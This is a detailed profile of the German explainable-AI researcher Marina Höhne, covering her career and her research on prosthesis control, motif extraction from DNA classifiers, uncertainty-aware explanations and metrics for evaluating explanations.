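# Marina Höhne: career and research from TU Berlin to ATB Potsdam

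## Her career, and why she wants AI models explained

Marina M.-C. Höhne is a German machine learning researcher who works on explainable AI (XAI), which develops methods for showing people what an AI model has learned or why it gave a particular output. She heads a department at the Leibniz Institute for Agricultural Engineering and Bioeconomy (ATB) in Potsdam and is a professor at the University of Potsdam. She published her early papers and doctoral thesis as Marina Vidovic. She first worked on controlling arm prostheses, then turned to explaining classifiers during her doctorate at TU Berlin. Since 2020 she has led a research group that builds explanation methods and tests whether people can trust them.

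### Basic concepts

Most of the models she studies are neural networks. A network consists of simple computing units, called neurons, and numerical parameters that set how strongly each neuron affects the next. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets these parameters by adjusting them over many examples until the network's outputs come close to the right ones. Someone with access to the finished network can print out every parameter and still not know what rule the network follows, which is why researchers call it a black box. Plattform Lernende Systeme, a German network of AI experts, compares large language models with aircraft. Engineers test each of the more than four million parts of an Airbus A340-600 separately, whereas a large language model has billions of parameters and it remains largely unclear what any single neuron does.

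A common aid is the heat map, which shows how much each part of an input contributed to the output. If a classifier labels a photograph "dog", the heat map may highlight the nose or the ear. One way to compute it is layer-wise relevance propagation, a method from 2015. It passes the score for the network's answer back through the layers, dividing it among the neurons according to their contribution, until every pixel has a share. The method also works for the words of a text. BIFOLD, the Berlin Institute for the Foundations of Learning and Data, credits it to a team under Klaus-Robert Müller of TU Berlin and Wojciech Samek of the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute. Müller also supervised Höhne's doctorate, so she learned the subject in one of the places where it was first developed.

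A heat map is a local explanation, which means it explains one decision on one input. Someone who wants to know how the model treats dogs in general has to look at many heat maps and guess the rule behind them. A global explanation describes what the model has learned overall, such as the concept to which a particular neuron responds. In *Explaining4.0*, her 2025 final report on the project that funded her research group, Höhne gives the move from local to global explanation as the project's main aim.

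Both kinds are hard to check, a problem she describes in the report as fundamental and still unsolved. In ordinary supervised learning, people label the data, so a researcher can compare the model's answers with the labels and count the errors. Explanations usually have no ground truth, or known correct answer, to check against. A person can outline the dog in a photograph, but the outline records where a human would look, and the model may have relied on the grass. If a heat map highlights the grass, a person can't tell from the picture alone whether it is a poor explanation or a faithful explanation of a poor model.

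### From Aachen to Potsdam

The dates of Höhne's career come mostly from institutions that employed or hosted her. BIFOLD's short biography, *Prof. Dr. Marina Marie-Claire Höhne (Née Vidovic)*, and ATB's press release on her appointment in Potsdam, *Boost for Data Science in the Bioeconomy*, agree on nearly everything. But they also share whole phrases, such as "time series data and domain adaptation" for her first job, so they probably draw on the same CV rather than confirming each other independently. Some of the dates can also be checked against thesis and publication databases.

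She studied technomathematics, which combines mathematics with engineering and computing, in Aachen and Berlin. In BIFOLD's 2021 profile of her, *Intelligent machines also need control*, she recalls that Müller's lecture on machine learning won her over at the start of the master's programme. She joined his group as a student assistant and took her master's degree in 2012. From 2012 to 2014 she worked in Vienna for Ottobock, a prosthesis manufacturer, on domain adaptation for prosthesis control. Domain adaptation means adjusting a model trained on one kind of data so that it works on another.

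Sources differ on when Höhne began her doctorate. According to ATB, she started a PhD on explainable AI at TU Berlin in 2014, after her job at Ottobock, and BIFOLD's short biography gives the same year. But in 2021 Höhne told BIFOLD that she did the doctorate through an industry cooperation with Ottobock, "working first in Vienna for two years and then at TU Berlin". That would put the start in about 2012, and the portrait also describes her as moving straight from her student job into the doctorate.

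Her publications and the title of her dissertation lend some support to the longer version. *Marina M.-C. Vidovic*, her entry in a computer science bibliography, lists affiliations with both TU Berlin and Otto Bock Healthcare in Vienna. The earliest paper in it is a 2014 conference paper on prosthesis control, and much of the research behind it probably dates from the Vienna years. *Marina Marie-Claire Vidovic*, her entry in the Mathematics Genealogy Project's database of doctorates, gives the dissertation's title as *Improving and interpreting machine learning algorithms with applications*. "Interpreting" fits the description of a PhD on explainable AI, but "improving" suggests something wider, most likely the prosthesis work. None of this shows when she enrolled. The simplest way to reconcile the two accounts is that she became a doctoral candidate in Berlin in 2014 and used research from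 Vienna in her thesis, but that is a guess.

TU Berlin awarded her a Dr. rer. nat., the German doctorate in the natural sciences, in 2017. The Mathematics Genealogy Project confirms the year, the university and her adviser, Müller. According to BIFOLD and ATB, she graduated summa cum laude. In 2016, she had won a best paper award at a workshop on explaining complex AI systems at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences.

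Höhne published this early work under her former name, Vidovic, so a search for "Höhne" alone is likely to miss the prosthesis papers and her first methods for explaining classifiers. The bibliographic entry for Vidovic lists four items from 2014 to 2017, including her thesis. Her ATB staff page, *Prof. Dr. Marina Höhne*, lists a 2019 article on clustering single-cell data under Vidovic and the papers from 2021 onwards under Höhne. Her name in print therefore changed between those years, some time after her doctorate.

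After her doctorate she took a year of parental leave and returned to Müller's chair in 2018 as a postdoctoral researcher. Until 2020 she gave lectures and seminars, supervised students from bachelor's to doctoral level, and continued to work on explainable AI and domain adaptation. That year she founded a junior research group at TU Berlin, the Understandable Machine Intelligence (UMI) Lab, with money from the German Federal Ministry of Education and Research (BMBF).

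BIFOLD dates her leadership of the group from February 2020, while Höhne gives 1 September 2020 as the first day of Explaining 4.0, the project behind the funding. The two dates need not conflict, since a group can exist before its project formally starts. In 2022 ATB expected the ministry's funding to run until the end of August 2024, but the project ended on 31 December of that year.

Höhne became a junior fellow at BIFOLD in 2021, and by November of that year she was also an associate professor at the University of Tromsø in Norway. Published accounts give slightly different titles for the Tromsø post, and none describes its duties or term. The post did involve some joint work, since Höhne names the university as one of her project's partners.

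On 1 November 2022 she moved to Potsdam through a joint appointment, a common arrangement in Germany in which a university and a research institute outside the university system fill one position together. She heads the department "Data Science in Bioeconomy" at ATB and is professor of "Digital Bioeconomy" at the University of Potsdam's Faculty of Mathematics and Natural Sciences. Bioeconomy here means the production and use of biological resources, from crops and livestock to the reuse of organic waste. A joint appointment gives the institute a link to students and doctoral candidates and the university a professor who can use the institute's laboratories and data. On *Joint Lab "Embedded Intelligence for Bioeconomy"*, a page about its computer scientists' cooperation with ATB, the university describes such appointments as a sign of particularly close cooperation. Höhne said she moved because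 she wanted to combine basic research with questions such as animal welfare and climate protection, and the UMI Lab went with her.

She was evidently still at ATB in 2026, since the institute's publication list includes her papers from that year on seed microbes and on measuring the moisture of harvested produce with laser scans. ATB's undated staff page places her in the same department and lists her as a member of BIFOLD, the Climate Change Center Berlin Brandenburg, and the ELLIS Society, a European association of machine learning researchers. She probably still holds the Potsdam professorship too, because it and the ATB post came as one appointment, and her 2025 report names the University of Potsdam and ATB together as the project's lead institution. The staff page does not mention Tromsø, but it has no heading for posts elsewhere, so it is unclear whether she still held the Norwegian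 post in 2026.

### Her case for understanding models before use

Höhne explained her reasons most fully in the 2021 portrait. She told BIFOLD that existing methods can identify the regions of an image that mattered for a decision, such as a dog's nose or ear, but that no single method gives a conclusive picture of how the model behaves as a whole. She thinks this is not enough in medicine and autonomous driving, where safety is at stake: "We need to know how the model behaves before we use it". She wants to minimise the risk of misbehaviour.

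The word "before" matters in her demand because a heat map explains a decision that the model has already made, and by then the patient may have the wrong diagnosis. Anyone who wants to know in advance what a model will do needs a global explanation, which is why her demand leads to the research programme she chose.

Counting a model's errors on a large set of cases it has never seen can be enough to decide whether to use it, without explaining how it works, if it will meet the same sort of data in use. But such a test can miss a shortcut that also works on the test data. Höhne gives the example of a network that recognises the class "monitor" by watermarks that often appear in the pictures, instead of by the object. If the test pictures carry the same watermarks, the network will pass, and the fault will show only on pictures without them. An explanation can reveal the shortcut beforehand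 if the explanation is itself correct, but there is no ground truth to check it against.

Her most concrete example came from medicine. Her group had worked with Bayesian neural networks, whose weights are probability distributions. This makes it possible to sample many versions of the same model, explain each one and compare the results. In the BIFOLD portrait, she suggested that explanations based on where the versions agree could point doctors to the tissue most likely to be cancerous and speed up the diagnosis. Regions that only some versions use could matter in screening, where overlooking something is the worse mistake. She was describing possible uses in 2021 and reported no clinical trial.

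When she moved to Potsdam, she made the same argument in more general terms. She no longer mentioned hospitals and cars, and said only that reliable use of AI requires "a certain transparency of the model". On the institute's website she says that one needs to know how the model behaves, but in *Boost for Data Science in the Bioeconomy* (2022), the version ATB sent to a science news service, she says that one needs to understand its behaviour. Someone therefore translated or edited the sentence at least once. The view is clearly hers, since she had already expressed it a year earlier, but the exact English words may be a press office's.

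By 2025 Höhne was making the same argument as in 2021, but framing it more broadly. She opens the final report with the spread of AI into areas that are critical for society and safety. She argues that this makes explanation more urgent, because black-box models perform impressively while well-founded methods for tracing their decisions are often lacking. She wrote this for the ministry that had paid for the work, which is a reason to treat her claim of urgency with some caution.

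ATB has adopted this reasoning in *Artificial Intelligence, Data Science and Digital Twins*, an overview of its research. The institute asks how far anyone can verify what an AI system computes, and whether the training data represent the real situation. It answers that marking the relevant areas of an image helps people to understand individual decisions and reduce possible misbehaviour, which closely follows her 2022 statement. The closest any of these texts comes to policy is a line in ATB's *Our research projects*, where the institute expects Explaining 4.0 to give better support for "ethical, legal and social issues" without specifying which. Her recent talks include one in 2025 on the path to a professorship and one in 2026 on finding learned artefacts in digital twins (computer replicas of physical systems). Neither her 2025 report nor the titles of these talks contain a position on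 the risks of advanced AI or on its regulation.

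## Doctoral research: prosthesis control and explaining classifiers

The papers Höhne published as Vidovic between 2014 and 2017 are about how to keep a muscle-controlled prosthesis working when the muscle signals change from day to day, and how to find out what a trained classifier has learned. A manufacturer later built the prosthesis method into a commercial controller. The explanation methods built on one another, starting with a tool for one type of DNA classifier and ending with a measure meant for any model.

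### Keeping a prosthesis usable from day to day

Someone who has lost a hand often still has many of the forearm muscles that moved it. When the person tries to close the missing hand, these muscles contract and produce small voltages, which electrodes on the skin record as a surface electromyogram (EMG). A controller typically cuts the EMG into overlapping windows of about 200 milliseconds and computes a few numbers for each electrode, such as the strength of the signal. A classifier uses these numbers to identify the intended movement, and the prosthesis's motors carry it out. To train the classifier, the wearer performs each movement on cue while the system records the signals.

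This works as long as the signals in daily use resemble those from training. But the wearer takes the prosthesis off at night, and the next morning the electrodes may sit slightly elsewhere. Sweat alters the contact with the skin, and a raised arm or a heavy bag changes which muscles are tense. The same intended movement then produces different signals. This is a covariate shift, a change in the distribution of a model's inputs between training and use. *Robust myoelectric pattern recognition methods for reducing users' calibration burden* (Wang, Ao and Li, 2024), a review of possible remedies, cites an experiment with four electrodes in which a one-centimetre shift increased misclassification by 15% to 35%, depending on the direction. *Questioning Domain Adaptation in Myoelectric Hand Prostheses Control* (Marano, Brambilla and colleagues, 2021) gives a prosthesis abandonment rate of about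 44% and attributes low acceptance to a lack of intuitive and dexterous control.

Wearers can retrain the classifier from scratch every time, but that takes many repetitions. Höhne and her co-authors proposed keeping the old classifier and correcting it with a little new data. The method is easiest to follow for linear discriminant analysis, the type of classifier Wright and Lock later applied it to in *Adaptive EMG Pattern Recognition Reduces Frequency and Improves Quality of At-Home Prosthesis*. This classifier stores the average signal pattern for each movement and one covariance matrix, a table of how the signal features vary together. It assigns a new window to the movement whose average is closest, after allowing for that variation.

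After refitting the prosthesis, the wearer briefly repeats each movement, which takes less than a minute in total. The system computes the averages and the covariance matrix again from this short recording. It then moves the old parameters part of the way towards the new ones, which statisticians call shrinkage. In its simplest form, shrinkage is a weighted average:

adapted value = (1 − λ) × old value + λ × new value

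Here λ lies between 0 and 1. If an electrode's average reading for "close hand" was 10 in the original training and 14 in the new recording, λ = 0.5 gives 12.

The method only partly adjusts the old parameters because the new recording is so short. With 32 signal features, the covariance matrix contains 528 different numbers, and a minute of data is too little to estimate them well. The old parameters were estimated from far more data, but that data was recorded on a different day, so a mixture of the old and new estimates can be more accurate than either.

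The first version appeared in *Covariate shift adaptation in EMG pattern recognition for prosthetic device control* (2014), which tested only able-bodied participants. One new trial per movement each day was enough to keep accuracy above 92% over five days. Vidovic, Hwang and colleagues then included amputees in *Improving the Robustness of Myoelectric Pattern Recognition for Upper Limb Prostheses* (2016). They first worked offline, running the classifier on previously recorded signals. For seven able-bodied people and four amputees, accuracy stayed above 92% over five days with adaptation and fell to 75% without it.

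Offline accuracy does not fully predict how well a prosthesis works, because a wearer who sees the hand make the wrong movement can change the muscle contraction. Vidovic and colleagues therefore also ran a three-day online experiment with eight able-bodied people and one amputee, in which the classifier responded live. Performance was 25% higher with adaptation than without.

The test with one amputee shows that the method can run live on the muscles left after an amputation. It can't show how much amputees gain on average or how often the method fails them, especially since amputations leave different muscles in different people. The results from able-bodied participants can't answer these questions either. Marano and colleagues describe an experiment in which another adaptation method helped able-bodied people but brought no relevant improvement for amputees. The four amputees in the offline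 analysis are better evidence, though still very few.

### Whether the old data help

Marano and colleagues doubt that domain adaptation helps prosthesis users. They used random forests, collections of decision trees that vote on the answer, and tested two algorithms that adapt a forest from old recordings to new ones. In one experiment, ten able-bodied people performed seven grasps twice a day for five days, and the last session served as the new data. A forest trained only on a person's earlier sessions reached 44% accuracy. A forest trained only on eight repetitions from the last session reached about 75%, and no combination of old and new data did better. Adaptation did not help eight amputees who performed 40 movements either.

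The two studies used different baselines, so their results may not conflict. The 2016 study compared 92% accuracy after adaptation with 75% for an uncorrected old classifier. Adaptation also improved on the uncorrected classifier in 2021, raising accuracy well above 44%. Marano and colleagues set a harder test by checking whether the old data still help once new data are available, which the 2016 comparison can't show. However, they adapted decision trees and did not test shrinkage, so their result does not directly refute Höhne's method.

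The amount of new data probably explains much of the disagreement. In *Low-Density sEMG Four-Finger Recalibration with Limited Calibration Data*, Won and Iwase (2026) recorded three able-bodied men who took an electrode armband off and put it back on. They compared a classifier trained only on new data with one trained on old recordings adapted to the new signals. With one new repetition per finger, the old recordings raised accuracy by 2.3 to 3.6 percentage points. With five repetitions, the gain shrank to 0.6 points for one man and became a small loss for the other two. The 2021 data show a similar but weaker pattern. After one repetition, accuracy was 62% with old recordings and 59% without them, and after eight there was no gain. The 2026 results are thin evidence because they come from three men tested offline, but they suggest that old data are most useful when the new recording is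 very short, as it was in Höhne's method.

The 2016 method has also had the harder test of use in people's homes. Coapt, a US manufacturer, built it into its Complete Control Gen2 controller and made it the default. With adaptation off, the controller deletes the old model at each recalibration and learns only from the new data. Wright and Lock, who work for Coapt, had five prosthesis wearers use each setting for eight weeks without knowing which was active. With adaptation, three recalibrated less often, by 43% on average, one slightly more often, and one almost twice as often. Four of the five said they had better control with adaptation.

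These results are preliminary, and the company has an interest in them. Adaptation was also the factory setting, so the wearers were used to it before the trial began. Still, a 16-week home trial with five amputees is better evidence about daily use than a three-day laboratory test with one.

Researchers have since moved on to neural networks. In *A Deep Transfer Learning Approach to Reducing the Effect of Electrode Shift*, Ameri, Akhaee and colleagues (2019) retrained an existing network with a few seconds of data per movement. In tests on 13 able-bodied people, this worked better than earlier adaptation methods based on discriminant analysis.

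### Finding the pattern behind a DNA classifier

Höhne's first explanation methods were for support vector machines (SVMs), a type of classifier that was widespread before neural networks replaced it. SVMs were already good at recognising splice sites in DNA, the points where a cell cuts the RNA copy of a gene to remove some pieces and join the rest. The SVM gives each sequence a score s, and a positive score means "splice site". Biologists also want to know which pattern of letters, or motif, the score depends on.

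The SVM in question adds up a weight for every short sequence that it finds at every position. Reading the weights directly is misleading, because short sequences overlap and share the credit. Sonnenburg and colleagues had therefore introduced positional oligomer importance matrices in 2008 (an oligomer here is just a short sequence). These tables contain an importance value for each short sequence y at each position j:

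Q = E[s(X) | y at j] − E[s(X)]

X is a random DNA sequence in which all four letters are equally likely, and E stands for the average. The first term is the average score of all sequences that have y at position j, and the second is the average score of all sequences. Q is therefore how much having y at position j raises or lowers the average score.

For example, suppose a classifier takes sequences of two letters, and its score s is 1 if the sequence starts with A and 0 otherwise. Four of the 16 possible sequences start with A, so the average score is 0.25. Sequences starting with A always score 1, so A in first place has an importance of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Sequences starting with C, G or T always score 0, so each of these letters has an importance of −0.25 there. Fixing the second letter leaves the average at 0.25, so every letter in second place has an importance of 0. The table correctly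 shows that only the first place matters and that A is the letter that raises the score.

This explanation is global and describes only the classifier, because it averages over random sequences, most of which do not occur in any genome.

These tables become too large for longer patterns. Each place can hold any of four letters, so a table for sequences of length k needs 4^k values per position, which is about 1,000 for length 5 and about 1,000,000 for length 10. Most of these values repeat the same information. In the two-letter example, a table of pairs uses 16 values to express the single fact that the sequence must start with A. Real motifs can be 20 letters long, and a table for that length is impossible to compute or read.

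Vidovic, Görnitz and colleagues (2015), in *SVM2Motif*, solved this by working backwards from the SVM's importance table. They start with a guess at the motif, consisting of a probability for each letter in each place and a starting position. They calculate the importance table that this guess would produce, then adjust the guess to minimize the squared difference from the SVM's actual table. For long motifs, they cut the guess into overlapping pieces of two or three letters, so they only need the small tables.

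The search can get stuck in a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best one, so the result can depend on the first guess. The researchers chose this guess by hand, using a summary table to estimate the number, length and starting positions of the motifs.

They first tested the method on 10,000 randomly generated sequences. They had inserted the motif CCTATA into a quarter of these, so they knew what the method should find. It recovered the motif even when each letter had a 60% chance of mutating. It failed at 70%, but by then the SVM itself was right only 62% of the time and had learned little that the method could explain. The method also recovered two overlapping motifs and a 200-letter motif.

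For human splice sites, the researchers compared their result with the known motif in JASPAR, a public database. A score of 100 means an exact match, but even a motif that gives all four letters equal probability everywhere gets at least 62.5, so small differences near the top matter. With 400, 700 and 2,000 positive examples, SVM2Motif scored between 98.5 and 98.9, while MEME, a well-known motif finder, scored between 89.9 and 94.8. The comparison somewhat favours SVM2Motif because the researchers inserted two letters of the motif, A and G, by hand. These letters appear in every sequence of the data set, so the SVM can't learn anything from them.

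A close match with the database requires both that the SVM learned the biological motif and that the method read it out correctly.

In *ML2Motif*, Vidovic, Kloft and colleagues (2017) extended the approach to other models, including neural networks. The exact calculation of the importance table had worked only for one kind of SVM, so they replaced it with sampling. They generated random sequences, ran them through the model and averaged the scores. This requires no knowledge of the model's inner workings, and 1,000 samples were enough for a close approximation.

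They also changed the search for the motif and offered a proof that the new version is convex, which would mean that it can't get stuck short of the best solution. The proof does not hold in general. Suppose a classifier gives 1 to the sequences AA and CC and 0 to all others. The motif AA reproduces the first score but misses the second, for a squared error of 1, and the motif CC does equally well. The motif halfway between them, in which A and C are equally likely in both places, gives 0.25 each to AA, AC, CA and CC, for an error of 1.25. In a convex problem, the error halfway between two equally good solutions can't be higher than theirs. The paper's formula adds a constant to every target score, but that raises all three errors equally, so the halfway motif still has the highest error.

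The experiments are better evidence that the new search is an improvement. Vidovic and colleagues repeated each of them ten times on the splice-site data, with these average scores:

| Training sequences | MEME | SVM2Motif | ML2Motif with an SVM | ML2Motif with a neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 89.3 | 97.8 | 99.0 | 98.9 |
| 6,000 | 94.7 | 97.9 | 99.5 | 99.4 |
| 30,000 | not finished after 20 hours | 97.1 | 99.5 | 99.6 |

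They then tried a problem without a known answer. Enhancers are stretches of DNA that increase the activity of genes. An SVM distinguished enhancers from other DNA with 95% accuracy, compared with 77% for an earlier method. ML2Motif found three motifs that consisted almost entirely of the letter G, and two of these were enough to rank the test sequences better than the earlier method did. The researchers concluded that runs of G are the key to understanding enhancers.

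The result shows only that runs of G separate the enhancers from the other sequences in this data set. The two groups may differ in G for reasons unrelated to how enhancers work. ML2Motif also assumes that a motif always appears in the same place, but the importance values in this experiment were spread over the whole sequence, and the researchers suspected that the motifs might vary in position.

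### The Measure of Feature Importance

The sampling idea comes from a short paper of the previous year. Vidovic, Müller and colleagues (2016), in *Feature Importance Measure for Non-linear Learning Algorithms*, introduced the Measure of Feature Importance (MFI), which applies to images as well as sequences. Its year and subject make it the likely winner of her NeurIPS workshop award. The definition is:

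S(t) = E[s(X)φ(X) | f(X) = t]

X is again a random input, and s(X) is the model's score. The function f picks out a feature, such as one pixel, and t is the value the feature must have. The function φ sets the kind of explanation.

For a local explanation, φ is always 1 and can be left out. To explain why a model classified an image as it did, the researchers take one pixel of that image and average the model's scores for random images with the same value at that pixel. Doing this for every pixel gives a heat map. In the two-letter DNA example, this average is 1 for A in first place and 0 for C. Each average equals the earlier importance value plus the overall average of 0.25.

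For a global explanation, there is no condition on f, and φ(X) is the input itself. The result is an average of many random images, each weighted by its score. After a correction for the average score and the average image, pixels stand out if they tend to be bright when the score is high.

Both versions can miss features that matter only in combination. If a model gives a high score when exactly one of two pixels is on, the average score is the same whether the first pixel is on or off, so the pixel looks irrelevant. To detect such interactions, Vidovic and colleagues added kernel MFI, which measures similarity between whole inputs and between scores.

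They tested kernel MFI on an SVM and a small neural network that distinguished handwritten 3s from 8s. Using 1,000 samples, they found that both models relied on the strokes that close the open side of a 3 and turn it into an 8. A person would expect this, but the explanation could still be wrong, so they checked it by blurring the pixels one after another, starting with those that kernel MFI ranked highest. The models' performance fell much faster than when they blurred pixels at random.

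The main strength of the blurring test is that it checks the explanation against the model's behaviour instead of human expectations. But random order is a weak baseline because many pixels in a picture of a digit are blank background, so any method that finds the digit at all should do better.

The local version also helped explain mistakes. In three test images of an 8, the closing strokes were missing or too faint, and the SVM classified the images as 3s.

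The main limit of MFI is computing time, which grew almost exponentially with the number of samples. The researchers settled on 1,000 samples as a compromise and suggested speeding MFI up with better sampling techniques, a plan Höhne returned to at the UMI Lab. The ordinary version was used sooner, as the formula behind the sampling step in ML2Motif. In that paper, Vidovic and colleagues also suggested using MFI to find which combinations of electrodes matter most for recognising hand movements from muscle signals.

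## The UMI Lab's experiments on uncertainty and on testing explanations

In 2019 the German research ministry invited women to apply for grants to lead AI research groups, aiming to increase the number of qualified women in the field and their influence. Höhne told BIFOLD that the timing was not ideal, so soon after her parental leave, but she applied and won the grant for Explaining 4.0. She advertised three doctoral positions and received twenty applications, all from men. She then posted the jobs on Twitter, where by her account around 70,000 people read the notice. She appointed two women and one man.

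The records differ on the project's end date and funding as well as its start date. Höhne gives the end date as December 2024 in her long final report and December 2025 in a shorter one, *Explaining 4.0*. BIFOLD puts the grant at two million euros over four years, but the long report's table of main items totals 657,345.89 euros, most of it for staff. None of these documents explains the differences.

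The plan was to develop global explanations in six work packages. One was meant to speed up the Measure of Feature Importance, a method from Höhne's doctoral years, though no paper in the project's publication list has it in its title. The emphasis moved towards testing explanations and analysing the inner workings of large models because, according to Höhne, new publications, methods and models had appeared in the meantime. She adds that the lack of ground truth was a problem in one work package after another. Doctoral researchers did most of the work under her scientific direction and are first authors on most of the papers below.

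### Explaining many networks instead of one

An ordinary network has one fixed set of weights and produces one heat map per image. The map does not show whether another network that fits the training data equally well would have relied on the same pixels. In *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks*, Bykov, Höhne and colleagues (2021) used Bayesian neural networks to study this question. The paper, published in a journal in 2025, lists Höhne as an equal contributor and a corresponding author.

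The researchers draw 100 sets of weights from the Bayesian network's distribution and compute a heat map of the same image for each resulting network. Each pixel then has 100 relevance values. The 5th percentile of these values goes into an "intersection" map, where a pixel stands out only if about 95 of the networks rely on it. The 95th percentile goes into a "union" map, where a pixel stands out even if only a handful of networks rely on it.

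Suppose the image is a tissue scan, and 95 of the 100 networks mark one pixel as evidence of cancer while only 12 mark another. The pixel with 95 marks appears in both maps, and a pathologist might look there first. The pixel with 12 marks appears only in the union map. It could belong to a small tumour that most of the networks miss, which would matter in screening, or it could be a quirk of those 12 networks, and the count doesn't show which. The 95 marks also don't mean a 95% chance of cancer, because all the networks learned from the same data and can share a mistake.

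Bykov and colleagues found such a shared mistake in a well-known set of photographs, where many pictures of horses carry a watermark. The watermark stood out even in the intersection map, so nearly all the networks used it to recognise horses. Here the agreement was useful because it showed that the model relied on the watermark consistently, and that the watermark had not just appeared by chance in one heat map.

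Averaging the 100 maps is simpler, and for several common explanation methods it gives the same result as explaining the networks' average prediction. But an average can hide differences in how the networks work. When the researchers grouped the maps for one picture of trousers by similarity, they found seven clusters.

To measure the maps' quality, they pasted handwritten digits onto random photographs. The photographs are unrelated to the digits, so a good map should mark only the digit. They obtained their networks in three ways: by training 100 of them separately, by switching off random neurons in one network each time it ran (dropout), and by estimating how far one network's weights could move and still fit the data (the Laplace approximation). Each cell below gives the share of positive relevance that fell inside the digit, followed by a ranking score, which is 1 if every digit pixel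 ranks above every background pixel and 0.5 at chance.

| Source of the networks | Standard heat map | Intersection | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 separate networks | no single network to explain | 99.99% / 0.16 | 77% / 0.88 |
| Dropout | 92% / 0.53 | 99% / 0.17 | 87% / 0.86 |
| Laplace approximation | 85% / 0.54 | 78% / 0.15 | 70% / 0.86 |

The union map found more of the digit but included some of the background. The intersection map was very precise with two of the three kinds of network. With the Laplace approximation, it did worse than the standard heat map and varied enormously from image to image, so its precision depends on how the networks were produced. The intersection map's ranking scores were also far below chance. Relevance can be negative and probably varies most on the digit, which would push the lowest values there below those of the background.

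The cancer experiment used 22,302 image patches from 200 lung cancer cases at the Charité hospital in Berlin, in which pathologists had marked the cancerous cells. The standard map had a ranking score of 0.65, the union map 0.72 and the intersection map 0.61. This gives some support to using union maps in screening. Höhne also suggested that high agreement could point doctors to the tissue most likely to be tumour, but the experiment offers no support for this because the researchers did not report what share of the relevance fell on cancerous cells. They also did not compare doctors working with and without the maps.

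NoiseGrad, a 2022 method with Bykov and Hedström as joint first authors and Höhne as last author, applies a similar idea to an ordinary network. It multiplies each weight θ by a random number close to 1:

θᵢ = θ × νᵢ, where νᵢ is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 1

NoiseGrad adds random noise to the weights of several copies of a network, produces an explanation from each copy, and averages the results. A weight of 0.50 might become 0.53 in one copy and 0.48 in the next. According to Bykov and colleagues, the averaging greatly reduces the erratic jumps in a network's gradients that make many heat maps speckled. A related method, FusionGrad, adds noise to the input as well.

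### Deciding what to explain

Some explanation methods need a lot of computation. LIME, a popular one, runs the model on thousands of altered copies of a single input. In *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026) asked whether, before generating an explanation, one can predict with little computation that it will be unreliable.

The system measures how much different versions of the model disagree, such as the 100 trees of a random forest. The versions tend to give different predictions for cases about which the training data contain little information. If the disagreement is below a threshold, the system computes the explanation. Otherwise, it either postpones the explanation or uses a more thorough method that takes more computation.

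To test the signal, they explained predictions made from tables of measurements of wines, beans and rice grains, then added noise to the measurements and explained the predictions again. They counted an explanation as stable if it ranked the features in nearly the same order both times. For the rice data, which have seven features, at least 18 of the 21 pairs of features had to keep their order.

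When the system postponed the most uncertain half of the cases, 73.5% of the remaining explanations were stable for wine, 99.6% for beans and 100% for rice. But many explanations were already stable before any selection, about 64%, 81% and 88% respectively, judging by the paper's precision and recall figures. The system also postponed 43% of the stable explanations for rice. Postponing only 30% of the cases would have been better for beans and rice, since about 99% or more of the remaining explanations were still stable and the system postponed far fewer stable ones.

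In one setup, measuring the uncertainty took 50 runs of a neural network and a LIME explanation took 5,000, so the check added 1% to the computation. Postponing half the explanations therefore reduced the total to 51% of the computation needed to explain every case. For the wine data, however, this did not improve the LIME explanations, whose average stability fell slightly, from 0.747 to 0.725.

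Mikriukov and colleagues also argue that explanations are more faithful when the model is certain of its prediction. When they replaced the features that an explanation ranked highest with typical values, the model's output changed more if the model had been certain. This is weaker evidence than the stability results, because the output may change more for a confident prediction whichever features are replaced. The threshold also has to be set separately for each data set. Postponing explanations of uncertain predictions is awkward, since those are often the predictions a user would most want explained.

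### Testing the explanations

An explanation method can be stable but useless, for example if it returns the same heat map for every image. Quantus, a free software library with Hedström as first author and Höhne as last, therefore collects tests of several properties. Faithfulness tests check whether an explanation reflects what the model uses, and robustness tests check whether it stays similar when the input changes slightly. Others measure whether the explanation highlights the right object, whether it is simple, and whether randomizing the model's weights changes it. By 2025, according to Höhne, Quantus had more than 35 metrics and 55,000 downloads.

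Pixel-flipping is one of the faithfulness tests. In the version that Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne (2025), in *Evaluate with the Inverse*, use, it works as follows:

1. Rank the pixels by the relevance that the explanation gives them.
2. Set every pixel to zero and record the model's score for the class.
3. Restore the most relevant pixel and record the score again, then the next most relevant, until the image is complete.
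4. Average the recorded scores.

For example, a model might label a four-pixel image "dog" with a score of 0.9. If the explanation ranks the most important pixels first, the score rises quickly, say through 0.1, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, for an average of 0.68. If it ranks them last, the scores might be 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, for an average of 0.32.

A known weakness of the test is that an image consisting mostly of zeros is unlike anything in the training data, so the model's score may partly reflect how unusual the image is. Replacing the pixels with a blur or an average colour would also produce unusual images, and might give a different result.

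Metrics also give conflicting results because they calculate the same property in different ways. Faithfulness correlation removes random groups of pixels and checks whether the model's score drops most for the groups the explanation rated most relevant. In *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) compared three explanation methods using this metric and pixel-flipping, which is also meant to measure faithfulness. The simplest method ranked first on one metric and last on the other.

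They built MetaQuantus, a tool for testing the metrics. Höhne is one of the paper's two corresponding authors. Without ground truth, the researchers could not check whether a metric measures faithfulness, so they checked whether it behaves consistently. MetaQuantus adds noise either to the image or, with NoiseGrad's formula, to the model's weights. If the noise is too weak to change the predicted class, the metric's scores and its ranking of explanation methods should stay much the same. If the noise is strong enough to change the class, the scores should change clearly and get worse. MetaQuantus rates how well the metric meets each of these four expectations on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average is the metric's overall score.

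The researchers tested ten metrics on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Overall scores ranged from 0.48 for faithfulness correlation to 0.70 for pixel-flipping. Under weak noise in the image, faithfulness correlation gave an explanation method the same rank as before only 34% of the time, close to the 33% expected from guessing among three ranks. Pixel-flipping gave the same rank 71% of the time.

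A metric can hardly reach the ideal score of 1, though Hedström and colleagues stress that none did. One of the four numbers is an average p-value from a test of whether weak noise has changed the metric's scores. If the noise only scatters the scores at random, the p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average about 0.5. Such a metric could score at most about 0.88 overall, even if its other three numbers were perfect. Comparing the metrics with each other is therefore more informative than looking at their distance from 1. The researchers also acknowledge that consistency does not prove that a metric measures what it should.

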